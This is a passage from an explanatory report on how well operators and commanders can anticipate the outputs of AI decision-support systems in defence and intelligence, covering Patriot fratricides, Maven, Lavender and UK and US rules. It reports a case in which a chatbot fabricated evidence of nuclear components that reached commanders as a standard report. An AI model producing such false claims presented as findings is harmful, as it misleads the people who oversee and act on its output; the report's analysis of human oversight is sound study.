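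Radiologists' skill without the AI didn't predict how much they benefited from it either. A radiologist who does badly on an X-ray partly through bad luck will tend to do better on it the next time, with or without AI. Yu and colleagues therefore measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, and found no clear relationship. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain more only when the same cases were used for both.

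The size of the AI's error was a better guide to how much it would help. Radiologists gained more from accurate predictions, and inaccurate ones made their performance worse. A commander forecasting how a system will affect a team may therefore learn more from the system's record on similar cases than from the operator's professional background.

Seniority may still help predict the team's accuracy, as opposed to how much the AI will improve it. In the meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior doctors working with AI were less accurate than senior ones after allowing for scan type. Scan type and seniority together explained about half of the variation between studies.

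None of these studies asked anyone to forecast a joint decision, but three others examined information that could help with such a forecast. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. At that rate, an operator who would adopt it 60% of the time at a confidence of three would do so about 47% of the time at four and 34% at five. A commander could therefore ask operators how confident they are in their own answer before they see the AI's. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

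*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much information an AI's confidence adds to people's own judgements. In data from 1,088 people, this measure predicted how much AI advice improved their accuracy. But the comparison covered only four tasks, and the measure predicted the average improvement on each task, not what any individual would decide.

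*Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) comes closest to forecasting the joint decision. It proposes a mathematical model of how a person will decide when the AI's recommendation appears immediately, when it appears after the person's own answer, or when only an explanation appears. The model treats each decision separately, so it couldn't predict that an operator will reject the next few recommendations because the last one embarrassed her.

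### Is a supervisor easier to predict than a teammate?

How operators respond to outputs also depends on their role. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) compares two views of that role in defence and security. In supervisory control, the operator plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. The division of work is largely fixed in advance. In human-machine teaming, person and machine work towards a shared goal and can exchange tasks as the situation changes.

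Supervision looks easier to forecast, because the system's output becomes the joint decision unless the operator intervenes, and a written procedure can state when she should. It is less certain that she will. Tsamados and colleagues' main criticism of supervision is that people who only monitor a machine lose track of the situation, become complacent and are slow to recognise a failure. An operator who accepts every output as a result may be very easy to predict, but the procedure would no longer describe what she does.

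When roles in a team change, a commander has to foresee who will do a task before he can foresee how they will do it. Tsamados and colleagues set out four requirements for teaming, two of which could make this easier. One is commitment, which means team members stick to an announced course of action when others depend on it. The other is a set of conventions, which a team can agree on in advance or develop through long experience. The remaining two are good communication and a shared understanding of the task and of each other's limits.

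A convention could remove most of the uncertainty in the radar example. If both operators agree to accept "hostile" unless the aircraft answers the radio, the commander needs to know only whether the aircraft answered and whether the operators keep to the agreement, not who is on watch.

Tsamados and colleagues prefer teaming for systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They argue that operators can't supervise such systems effectively, partly because operators don't know what normal behaviour to expect. But not knowing what to expect also makes it hard for a team to develop a shared understanding, which they consider arguably the most difficult requirement for these models. According to a 2024 concept note published by the UK government, even access to a system's source code may not be enough to predict its outputs, and prediction gets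 harder in changing conditions such as war.

There is little field evidence that conventions make human-machine teams more predictable. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of such teams. These studies took place mostly in laboratories and used simulations and computer games. Most studies in this area are also short, but conventions may take months to develop.

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) compared three divisions of work in a laboratory study. Participants played a physician deciding which patients should get scarce hospital beds in a pandemic. A software agent advised them, took over the patients they assigned to it, or handled every patient according to their instructions. Participants felt more engaged and followed the ethical guidelines more closely when the agent advised them or took only some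 of the patients. A hospital manager who knows the guidelines could presumably foresee more of the decisions under those two arrangements, but the study measured control and did not test whether anyone could predict the decisions.

On this evidence, supervision is probably easier to foresee in routine cases that a written procedure covers, provided the operator stays alert. In cases the procedure doesn't cover, an experienced crew's habits may be a better guide. A new crew with no procedure, no settled habits and changing roles would be the hardest to predict.

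### Is "teammate" the wrong word?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling software a teammate. According to the National Academies, he argues that the word raises expectations that designers can't meet and may leave users misled and disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the software serves people's goals and people stay in control.

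His objection is also relevant to anticipation. An operator who regards a system as a colleague may try to predict it as she would a person, which can fail badly, as it did for the students who watched the moon-landing AI. She may also expect it to tell her when it is struggling, as a human colleague would.

The National Academies' committee replies that calling something a teammate doesn't imply that it equals a person in ability, responsibility or authority. Military teams have long included animals, and a handler doesn't expect a search dog to look for survivors the way a human would. The committee finds the word useful because it gets designers to think about what team members need from one another, such as coordination and mutual support. The committee also holds that a human-AI team will not outperform its members unless the people in it can understand and predict the AI.

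The reply is convincing for systems that act with some independence, but less so for simple decision support. The committee itself says that a soldier's map is not a team member, because team members must have some autonomy and depend on one another. By that standard, System B, with its single speed rule, is closer to a map. The formula for the joint decision applies whether the system is called a tool or a team member, since people can accept or reject the output of either.

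### How could someone test a team?

The most direct test is to give many operators the same cases more than once and record how their decisions vary. Suppose an air-defence unit has 20 operators and recordings of 40 radar tracks, including some that the system labels wrongly. Each operator judges every track with the system's help, then judges them all again several weeks later in a different order. Both rounds use the same software and the same saved outputs. If the system is a language model, the unit could run another round with fresh outputs to find out how much the system's randomness adds to the variation.

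For each track, the unit then reports how many operators reached each decision. An average over all the tracks would hide how much agreement varies from track to track. Repeating the cases also shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose 60% of the decisions on one track are "hostile". The table shows how often two decisions about that track would match under two possible explanations.

| Why 60% of the decisions are "hostile" | Same operator, both rounds | Two different operators |
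|---|---|---|
| Twelve operators always accept the label and eight always reject it | 100% | 49% |
| Every operator accepts it 60% of the time | 52% | 52% |

If twelve operators always accept the label, the commander can foresee the decision by checking who is on duty. If every operator wavers, the duty roster won't help him predict the decision, and the unit would do better to agree on a convention for such tracks.

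Yu and colleagues' study shows that experts will take a test of this kind. In one part, 33 radiologists each read the same 60 cases four times, with and without AI and with and without the patient's history. The researchers used the results to measure the AI's effect on accuracy. The same design could show how much the radiologists' decisions differed on each case, but to measure how often individuals change their minds, the radiologists would have to read the cases again under identical conditions.

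The unit should also test whether the commander can predict the operators' decisions. Before each session, he would see the track, the system's label and the operator's name, and write down the decision he expects. His predictions have to be more accurate than simply guessing that the operator will accept the label. If he first studies the operators' past decisions, those should come from different tracks than the ones in the test, for the same reason Yu and colleagues used separate cases.

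A sample of twenty operators gives only a rough estimate of how operators will classify any one track. If 60% of them classify it as hostile, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, and it would still be about ten points with 100 operators. A small unit could therefore identify the tracks that divide its operators, but not measure precisely how divided they are. Regulators would need similar figures if they adopted the proposal to govern human-machine teams instead of AI systems alone.

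The unit also has to report how many decisions were right. If all 20 operators accept a wrong "hostile" label in both rounds, their decisions don't vary and the commander can predict every one, but the team would still fire on a friendly aircraft. This has happened in real incidents when crews accepted a label unchecked.

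## What do military and intelligence cases show?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing all three men aboard. Both times, the Patriot crews believed they were firing at a missile.

These incidents can show what the people involved needed to know. Some needed to know how the system would respond to an unusual input. For others, knowing this would have made no difference, because the data were out of date or because nobody checked an output although there was time. Like the surprises that airline pilots reported, the incidents can't show how often operators anticipate a system correctly.

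### One minute to identify an aircraft

A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, investigated how a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path matched stored criteria. The battery also sent an electronic request for the aircraft to identify itself as friendly but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment was faulty. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

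The board found the criteria very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised recognising general types of threat more than spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado changed course. They also had an incomplete picture of nearby air traffic, because some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States.

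Ten days after the Tornado, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. The crew had mistaken it for a ballistic missile.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot missile system for decades, traced the problem to early tests, which had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The Army did not fully correct the fault in later software or teach crews to expect it. Hawley also criticised training that relied on routine drills, which left crews overly trusting of the automation and without enough skill to question it.

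Even rare errors can make a warning unreliable when real threats are rarer still. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles. A system that checked each of those flights once and mistook one in 4,000 for a missile would raise about ten false alarms. Even if it also detected all nine missiles, more than half of its "missile" labels would be wrong.

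The operators' failure to anticipate the system's output explains much of what happened to the Tornado. If they had practised with friendly aircraft coming in to land without working identification equipment, they might have expected the computer to label one a missile, which would have given them a reason to wait. Trust was also a cause, but their superiors had trained them to trust the system, and the missing equipment made its label harder to check. The inquiries can't establish what the operators would have predicted if they had seen the same flight path a week earlier.

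### A false report in a familiar format

Unlike the Patriot crews, who knew that a computer had produced the label, US commanders prepared to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 without knowing that a chatbot had produced the evidence against it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which relies on four anonymous sources.

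According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN's report at length, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot to analyse the cargo manifest of a ship in the Middle East. The United States was at war with Iran at the time. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

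The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command. Military aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and called the operation off. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

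The report's format seems to have helped the mistake get so far. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other". Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

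A report's format can be good evidence that its contents are true when producing the report takes work. Suppose analysts have 100 leads, half of them true, and check each one before writing it up. Their checks let through 45 true leads and five false ones, so commanders learn from experience that nine reports in ten are right. If AI then turns all 100 leads into reports without checking them, the reports will look the same but only half will be right, so the format will no longer be evidence that a lead is true.

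Readers may not notice the drop in accuracy if only a few analysts let AI write up leads unchecked. Suppose analysts check 900 of 1,000 leads in the usual way and let AI write up the other 100 unchecked. The share of reports that are right falls only from 90% to 83%, but the unchecked leads, a tenth of the total, account for more than half of the false reports.

The analyst could probably have anticipated the output of the second step quite well, since a standard report has predictable headings and tone. But that wouldn't have helped the analyst predict whether the report's central claim was true. The commanders were in a worse position, because they received what was in effect a joint decision by the analyst and the chatbot without knowing about the chatbot, so they couldn't allow for its weaknesses.

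Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, says the episode looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That may explain the mistake of the analyst, who evidently accepted the chatbot's conclusion, but not that of the commanders, who thought they were trusting an ordinary report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that there have always been intelligence officers who don't question where their data come from. But "with AI, it’s so much easier to be confident in the assessment", she said, and harder to see what it is based on.

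Unchecked trust explains this case better than failed anticipation. Officials caught the chatbot's mistake once they examined the report, without needing to predict it. An experienced user would still have known that chatbots sometimes make things up, and might have checked sooner. The Maritime Executive adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before, so some people in the military already knew what kind of mistake to expect, as some had known about Patriot's faults.

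Much about the episode remains unknown. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), did not say where it was bound. Writing in a Chinese state newspaper, Feng (*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, 2026) reports that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Keating notes that nobody has explained exactly how the analyst used the chatbot.

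These gaps make it difficult to judge what the analyst should have foreseen. If the chatbot was asked what the ship was carrying, it may have invented an answer. If it was asked whether any of the cargo could be used in a nuclear programme, it may have listed possibilities that the analyst took for a finding. It is also unclear how much time passed between the report and the planned boarding, and so how many people had a chance to check the report.

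### What is known about the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, though other reports give slightly different figures. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September 2026, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

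The strike was part of a campaign that used the Maven Smart System, which analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states, citing Reuters, that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" is a broad word and doesn't mean that the software chose every target. In March 2026, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status.

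O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, since many people can work at once and planners may have prepared targets well in advance. It is not publicly known how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

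The best-supported explanation for the strike is outdated information. Keating writes that outdated data in the system were the likely cause. Erfan, whose newsletter is openly partisan, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. The newsletter's headline overstates this evidence, because AI was only one of several causes the officials named.

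According to a Los Angeles Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found two central failures. Others missed an intelligence analyst's note that identified the site as a school, and computer systems did not exchange information. Someone had evidently spotted the problem, but the warning didn't reach the people who could have stopped the strike.

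Maven's role is much less clear, and Keating describes it as a matter of "ongoing questions". The public evidence doesn't establish whether Maven recommended the school as a target or merely passed on an entry from an existing list. It also doesn't establish how the entry looked on the screen, whether it showed the age of the images, or what the people who approved the strike did to check it. They presumably expected a military target.

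If Maven did recommend the school because a database still described the site as military, an operator who understood how Maven used the database could have predicted the recommendation exactly. She would have been no less likely to approve it unless she also knew that the entry was out of date. On the available evidence, bad data explain the strike better than an inability to predict the software. Former officials made a similar point to O'Connor, much as aircraft designers used to answer surprised pilots. They said that the AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

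Operators can learn to anticipate errors caused by old data if the screen shows how old the data are. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets with 20 errors, 16 of the errors might be among the 100 targets that nobody has confirmed for five years. At ten minutes per target, checking the full list would take about 167 hours. Checking only the 100 old entries would take about 17 hours and could catch 16 of the errors. Because four wrong targets would remain, operators could use the age of the data to decide what to check first, but not to approve the rest.

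Keating reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, has since upgraded the system to review the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World.

The benefit of these changes will depend on what information the new checks can use. A second review of the same outdated image would probably confirm the first, while one that also searched analysts' notes might have found the warning about the school. The upgrades also change what operators should expect from Maven. If operators assume that the software has already checked the age of every record, they may stop checking it themselves. Unlike a silent second check, a visible warning such as "last confirmed six years ago" would help them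 foresee a mistake.

AI can speed up targeting without making it more careful. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose when the United States introduced AI into its targeting there. This doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, since a change in the number or type of strikes could have the same effect. It also doesn't show whether operators could tell which outputs were wrong.

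### Ten wrong names in a hundred

In Gaza, people reportedly knew how often their system made mistakes and used it anyway. Keating recounts a report in the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers early in the war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system meant to identify members of Hamas as targets. Lavender reportedly made errors as much as 10% of the time.

The original +972 investigation, published in 2024 and citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that one officer spent about 20 seconds checking each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources and not a list of people whom soldiers could attack.

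If the 10% figure is right, an officer with 100 names can expect about ten of them to be wrong, but the error rate doesn't identify which ones. His best guess for each name would still be that the system is right, so he would miss every error.

Checking a few randomly chosen names would not help much either. If the officer thoroughly investigated ten of the 100, he would find one of the ten errors on average, and about a third of the time he would find none.

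To do better, he needs to know what the wrong cases have in common. The watch officer in the strait did better once she knew that System A failed at night. Here, the wrong cases might involve phones that recently changed hands. The overall error rate could be 10% with or without such a pattern, so he can't tell from that figure alone whether one exists.

A quick check is useful only if it can detect the kind of mistake the system makes. Confirming that a target is a man would reveal that the system had picked out a woman by mistake, but not that it had confused a man with someone else. In the second case, the officer might approve the name with more confidence because it had passed a check.

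The 10% error rate could also become outdated. It describes the cases that somebody checked, and it may rise if the system processes a different group of people, if its users lower the score at which it flags a name, or if the fighters it is meant to identify change how they communicate.

The officers' inability to predict the system's output is therefore only part of the explanation. They could not tell in advance which names were wrong, but according to +972 they knew roughly how many errors to expect. By continuing with so little checking, they decided to accept those errors. Better predictions would not have changed that decision unless the officers also had the time and the orders to investigate doubtful names.

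### What do analysts need from an explanation?

An analyst has to see what a particular conclusion is based on to find the wrong name on a list or the false claim in a report. In a guide to explanation written for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, Chris Baber and colleagues describe explanation as a process by which people and AI systems establish and maintain common ground, rather than simply as text that comes with an output.

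In this framework, the two sides to an explanation must first agree on which features of a situation matter and why. The framework has three levels of relevance. The ship in the table is hypothetical.

| Level | What the explanation supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Features that typically occur together | This route, this shipping company and this type of pump appeared together in earlier smuggling cases. |
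| Belief | A reason why they occur together | The pump is suitable for enriching uranium, and smugglers choose this company because it rarely inspects cargo. |
| Policy | A justification of the belief, with its consequences for action | Two earlier seizures support this, so obtain photographs of the crates before sending anyone to board. |

An analyst who sees only the cluster can check whether the features are really there, for example by looking up the pump's model number. If she also sees the belief, she can dispute it. She may know that water treatment plants use the same pump, which would make an innocent explanation more likely. At the policy level, she can judge whether the evidence is strong enough for the proposed action, since it might justify another satellite photograph but not an armed boarding party.

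CREST's guidelines follow from this framework. An explanation should include the relevant causes and features, suit its audience's knowledge and goals, involve that audience, and, where necessary, give people information they can act on. Under the guidelines, a good cause is plausible and either directly affects the event or explains most of it. If a person caused the event, the explanation should also treat the act as deliberate. For the ship, the explanation would have to cover both what was in the crates and why someone would send nuclear components by that route.

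The advice to involve the audience is particularly relevant to anticipating a system's output. An analyst who can question the system might ask which document mentions the components, or rerun the analysis without the intercepted message. Before the rerun, she could write down whether she expects the conclusion to change. Hong and Roth's volunteers were poor at predicting how GPT-4 would respond when a question changed an earlier assumption, so she has good reason to rerun the analysis instead of relying on her guess.

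An analyst and a commander may need different explanations of the same conclusion. The analyst needs the sources and the reasoning. The commander has less time and mainly needs to know that a chatbot drew the conclusion, what the analyst did to verify it, and what would change it. According to the guide, people who use AI to communicate with one another must also share common ground. In the Chinese ship episode, the analyst passed on a conclusion, but the report's readers did not know how it had been reached.

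A person and a system can share common ground and both be wrong, and the guide's framework can't prevent this. If a database lists a school as a military building and an analyst believes it is one, discussing the building's relevant features may only make the analyst more certain. A language model may also give a persuasive reason for its answer that had no effect on that answer. An explanation therefore has to point to evidence outside the conversation, such as a dated photograph or a named document.

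Even one such line could prompt a commander to check. If the report on the Chinese ship had named the document that mentioned nuclear components, any reader could have asked to see it, and the analyst would have had no document to show if the chatbot had made the claim up.

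## What do defence and intelligence rules require?

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) says that any document or image produced with AI "must clearly state that AI has been used". This directive, known as JSP 936, applies to all the ministry's staff, including members of the armed forces who use AI systems. If the report on the Chinese ship had been British, it should have told its readers that AI had helped to write it.

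Such a label might have led the commanders to check the report sooner, but it would not have helped the analyst foresee what the chatbot would write. A rule requires foresight only if a system would fail to comply when its operators could not anticipate its outputs. Neither JSP 936 nor the US military's principles include such a requirement, although JSP 936 comes close.

### Reliable but not "entirely predictable"

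JSP 936 explicitly covers decision-support systems, including software that suggests courses of action or plans logistics. It exempts common office tools, but only where the risk from what they produce is low. A chatbot would be exempt when used to tidy up minutes, but probably not when an analyst uses it to write an intelligence report.

Some of its compulsory requirements would help operators indirectly. Developers must test a system across all the conditions it is designed for, including borderline cases, and disclose its known errors and weaknesses. After an update, they must test both old and new behaviour. In the strait, such tests would probably have revealed that System A failed at night.

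The UK Ministry of Defence defines a reliable system as one whose behaviour meets the intended outcomes "within acceptable performance criteria", and adds that its outputs need not be "entirely predictable". The ministry also accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual output, and relies on testing to show how well the system performs overall. It must not adopt a system whose unpredictable behaviour makes it too difficult to assure. Any other system could pass with a good enough test score, even if its operators had no idea which outputs would be wrong.

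The directive's passages on training come closest to requiring foresight. Operators need to understand a system's behaviour and limitations to decide how far to trust it, and their training must include unusual cases that put the human-machine team under strain. But the directive doesn't require anyone to test whether the training worked by asking operators to predict outputs, so the watch officer could attend a course on System A and start her first watch without having predicted any of its labels.

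A project team could add such a test without changing the directive, which already requires teams to write human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria. For example, a criterion might require trained operators to predict success or failure correctly in at least 75% of a set of unseen cases, half of which are failures.

The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. The second part of the directive, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a guide for military AI projects, so outsiders can't check whether it includes a test of how well operators can anticipate a system's outputs. Putting the first part into practice has also been difficult. The news aggregator Pulse Augur lists a 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow on the practical problems, and its summary suggests that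 assurance methods need further development.

### American principles and the push for speed

The US military adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Three of them relate to anticipation, but a system could satisfy each one even if its operators could not foresee its outputs.

| Principle | What it asks for | How an unpredictable system could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | Relevant staff have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and its methods. | Operators know how the supplier trained the system, but not which cases it gets wrong. |
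| Reliable | The system has well-defined uses, and testers check its safety and effectiveness in them. | It is right 90% of the time in its defined use, but operators see no pattern in the errors. |
| Governable | People can detect unintended consequences and switch the system off. | Operators switch it off after it has surprised them. |

These principles are still in force. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's auditors, describes the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" approach as the way it implements them. But the emphasis of American policy has shifted to speed. In January 2026, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy for "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), it was one of three memoranda that set an "AI-first" agenda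 at wartime speed. In June, the president told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

In a passage quoted by Defense One (2026), the strategy forbids models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with their ability to give "objectively truthful responses". In October, the Pentagon sent its buyers guidance on the president's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

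Truthfulness is a form of accuracy. If a model's answers were always true, operators could at least predict that its next answer would be true. Real models make mistakes, and a buyer who checks only how often a model makes them will not learn whether operators can predict when it will make one.

The strategy also requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", which could make outputs harder to anticipate because operators may try a system on tasks that nobody has tested. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) expect operators to do this with general-purpose language models unless someone has set clear boundaries. They are particularly concerned about products that resemble an all-purpose "battle buddy", because a conversational system encourages people to treat it as a human companion.

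Tests may also become easier to skip. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth listing test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". A Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery and isn't set by law, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board could therefore waive a foresight test that the Pentagon introduced as policy. Congress could prevent this by writing the test into law.

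The test would also need staff to run it. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts at that time. An office of that size could set a standard for testing operators, but the units that use the systems would have to do most of the testing.

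### What must an analyst explain?

Intelligence standards mostly govern the finished assessment. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the 2015 US standard for analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. They must also explain why a judgement has changed. If the analyst changed her assessment because the border forecast fell from 62% to 45%, she would have to find out whether new evidence or chance had caused the fall.

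She could do all of this after seeing the output, so she could meet the standard without having foreseen it. That may be good enough for someone with two days to prepare an assessment. It is less useful to an officer who has to respond to a warning within a minute, because she has no time to investigate the system's sources.

British proposals have a similar gap. A foreword to CETaS's (2024) report on AI in strategic decision-making argues that questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI as they do to traditional sources. The report recommends an accreditation programme for AI used in intelligence analysis. As Tsolova (2024) summarises it, a model would need to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and have a record of its biases and what developers had done about them. Each organisation would then check whether the system suited a particular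 problem. That check could test how well analysts anticipate the system's outputs, but predictability is not among the minimum requirements.

### Stricter rules for weapons than for advice

Predictability features more prominently in proposals on autonomous weapons. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The main US directive on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, is less explicit about whether operators must be able to predict a weapon's effects. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and tests to show that weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions. Testers could meet the testing requirement using their own expectations, without asking operators for theirs.

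Decision support falls outside most of these rules because a person takes the final decision. Probasco and colleagues exclude physical control, such as guiding a missile to its target, from their definition of decision support. JSP 936 separates robotic and autonomous systems from digital systems that give a person information. A footnote about autonomous systems mentions making them "sufficiently explainable and predictable". For digital systems, the directive instead warns that plausible but incorrect outputs may mislead operators.

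In practice, the boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is harder to draw. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. If a system lists targets and a commander approves each one in five seconds, the system counts as decision support, but the commander may contribute little more than he would if it controlled the weapon. At a hearing in Washington after the strikes of 2026, critics warned that AI targeting could outpace people's ability to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

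The Red Cross has urged armed forces to use AI decision support to assist human judgement, not to replace it. An operator can exercise judgement on an output she didn't foresee, for example by examining the evidence for an unexpected recommendation and sensibly rejecting it. But without foresight she can't plan for the system's mistakes, or know which outputs to examine when she has time for only a few. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites research warning that keeping a person in the decision process may give a "false sense of security".

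The United Nations has no binding standard for how predictable decision-support systems must be. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking governments and others for their views. One submission, from a project led by the Australian National University, gives academics' recommendations on AI in decisions about whether to go to war. *AI and International Security* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists human-machine interaction among the technology's risks.

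Probasco and colleagues come closer to addressing the problem by advising commanders to ask about the limits of the human-machine team "as a single system". They also recommend testing systems under different operating conditions, so that users know where the systems perform well and badly. An operator with that information could anticipate many errors if she could recognise those conditions.

### Certify predictability and audit the team

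Taddeo and colleagues proposed much more direct rules in 2022. They recommended that governance focus on human-machine teams, not only on AI systems, with shared standards and criteria for who and what should be in a team. A navy following this advice might approve System A only for officers who had been trained on its failures at night and had passed a test on them. The same software would need separate approval for a crew without that training.

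They also called for standards and certification schemes that assess predictability. A useful certificate would need to state who made the predictions, what information they had, and which cases they saw. It would also need an expiry condition, because a system update can make an operator's knowledge out of date.

Audits would then check how teams perform in service, for instance through repeated trials like those suggested for the air-defence unit. Taddeo and colleagues also wanted anyone deciding whether to use a team to consider unpredictability, including its possible effects on human rights and democratic values.

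JSP 936 adopts a small part of this approach. When people and AI learn from each other's behaviour in collaborative training, it requires case-by-case assurance of each team's overall behaviour. This requirement would not cover most operators, because the systems they use do not learn from them in this way.

### "As low as reasonably practicable", step by step

No certificate can guarantee that a system will never surprise its operators, so regulators also need a way to decide how much risk to accept. Taddeo and colleagues suggest adapting a principle from British safety law that requires organisations to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable".

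Suppose a foreign ministry has an AI system that warns embassies of unrest. It makes 1,000 forecasts a year, and 100 are wrong. In tests, analysts anticipate and correct 70 of these errors, so the ministry expects the other 30 to reach an embassy.

The ministry first sets two limits. More than 20 uncorrected errors a year would be unacceptable, however useful the system is, and fewer than two would need no further action. Between these limits, the ministry can use the system only if it has taken every reasonably practicable measure to reduce the risk. With 30 errors a year, it can't use the system yet.

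Next, it lists possible measures and estimates what each would cost and how many further errors it would prevent. The ministry values preventing one error at £10,000. Under the principle, it can reject a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which it interprets as more than three times the benefit. This is stricter than a simple cost-benefit test, which would reject any measure that cost more than it saved.

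| Measure | Yearly cost | Errors prevented | Value of preventing them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark forecasts that use old reports | £20,000 | 12 | £120,000 | Adopt |
| Train analysts to recognise likely failures | £60,000 | 8 | £80,000 | Adopt |
| Have a second analyst check doubtful forecasts | £100,000 | 4 | £40,000 | Adopt |
| Build a new system | £2,000,000 | 3 | £30,000 | Reject |

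Marking old reports reduces errors to 18, which is below the upper limit. The ministry must still take the next two measures, which reduce errors to six, because they are reasonably practicable. The second analyst costs two and a half times what the ministry saves, so a simple cost-benefit test would have ruled her out. A new system would cost about 67 times its benefit, so the ministry doesn't have to build one.

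The ministry then records the remaining risk and repeats the process whenever the system or its use changes. Taddeo and colleagues argue that the acceptable risk should be lower when a system supports decisions with greater impact. If the air force wanted to use the same forecasts to plan strikes, it might set the upper limit at five errors. Six would then be too many, and it would have to find another measure or do without the system.

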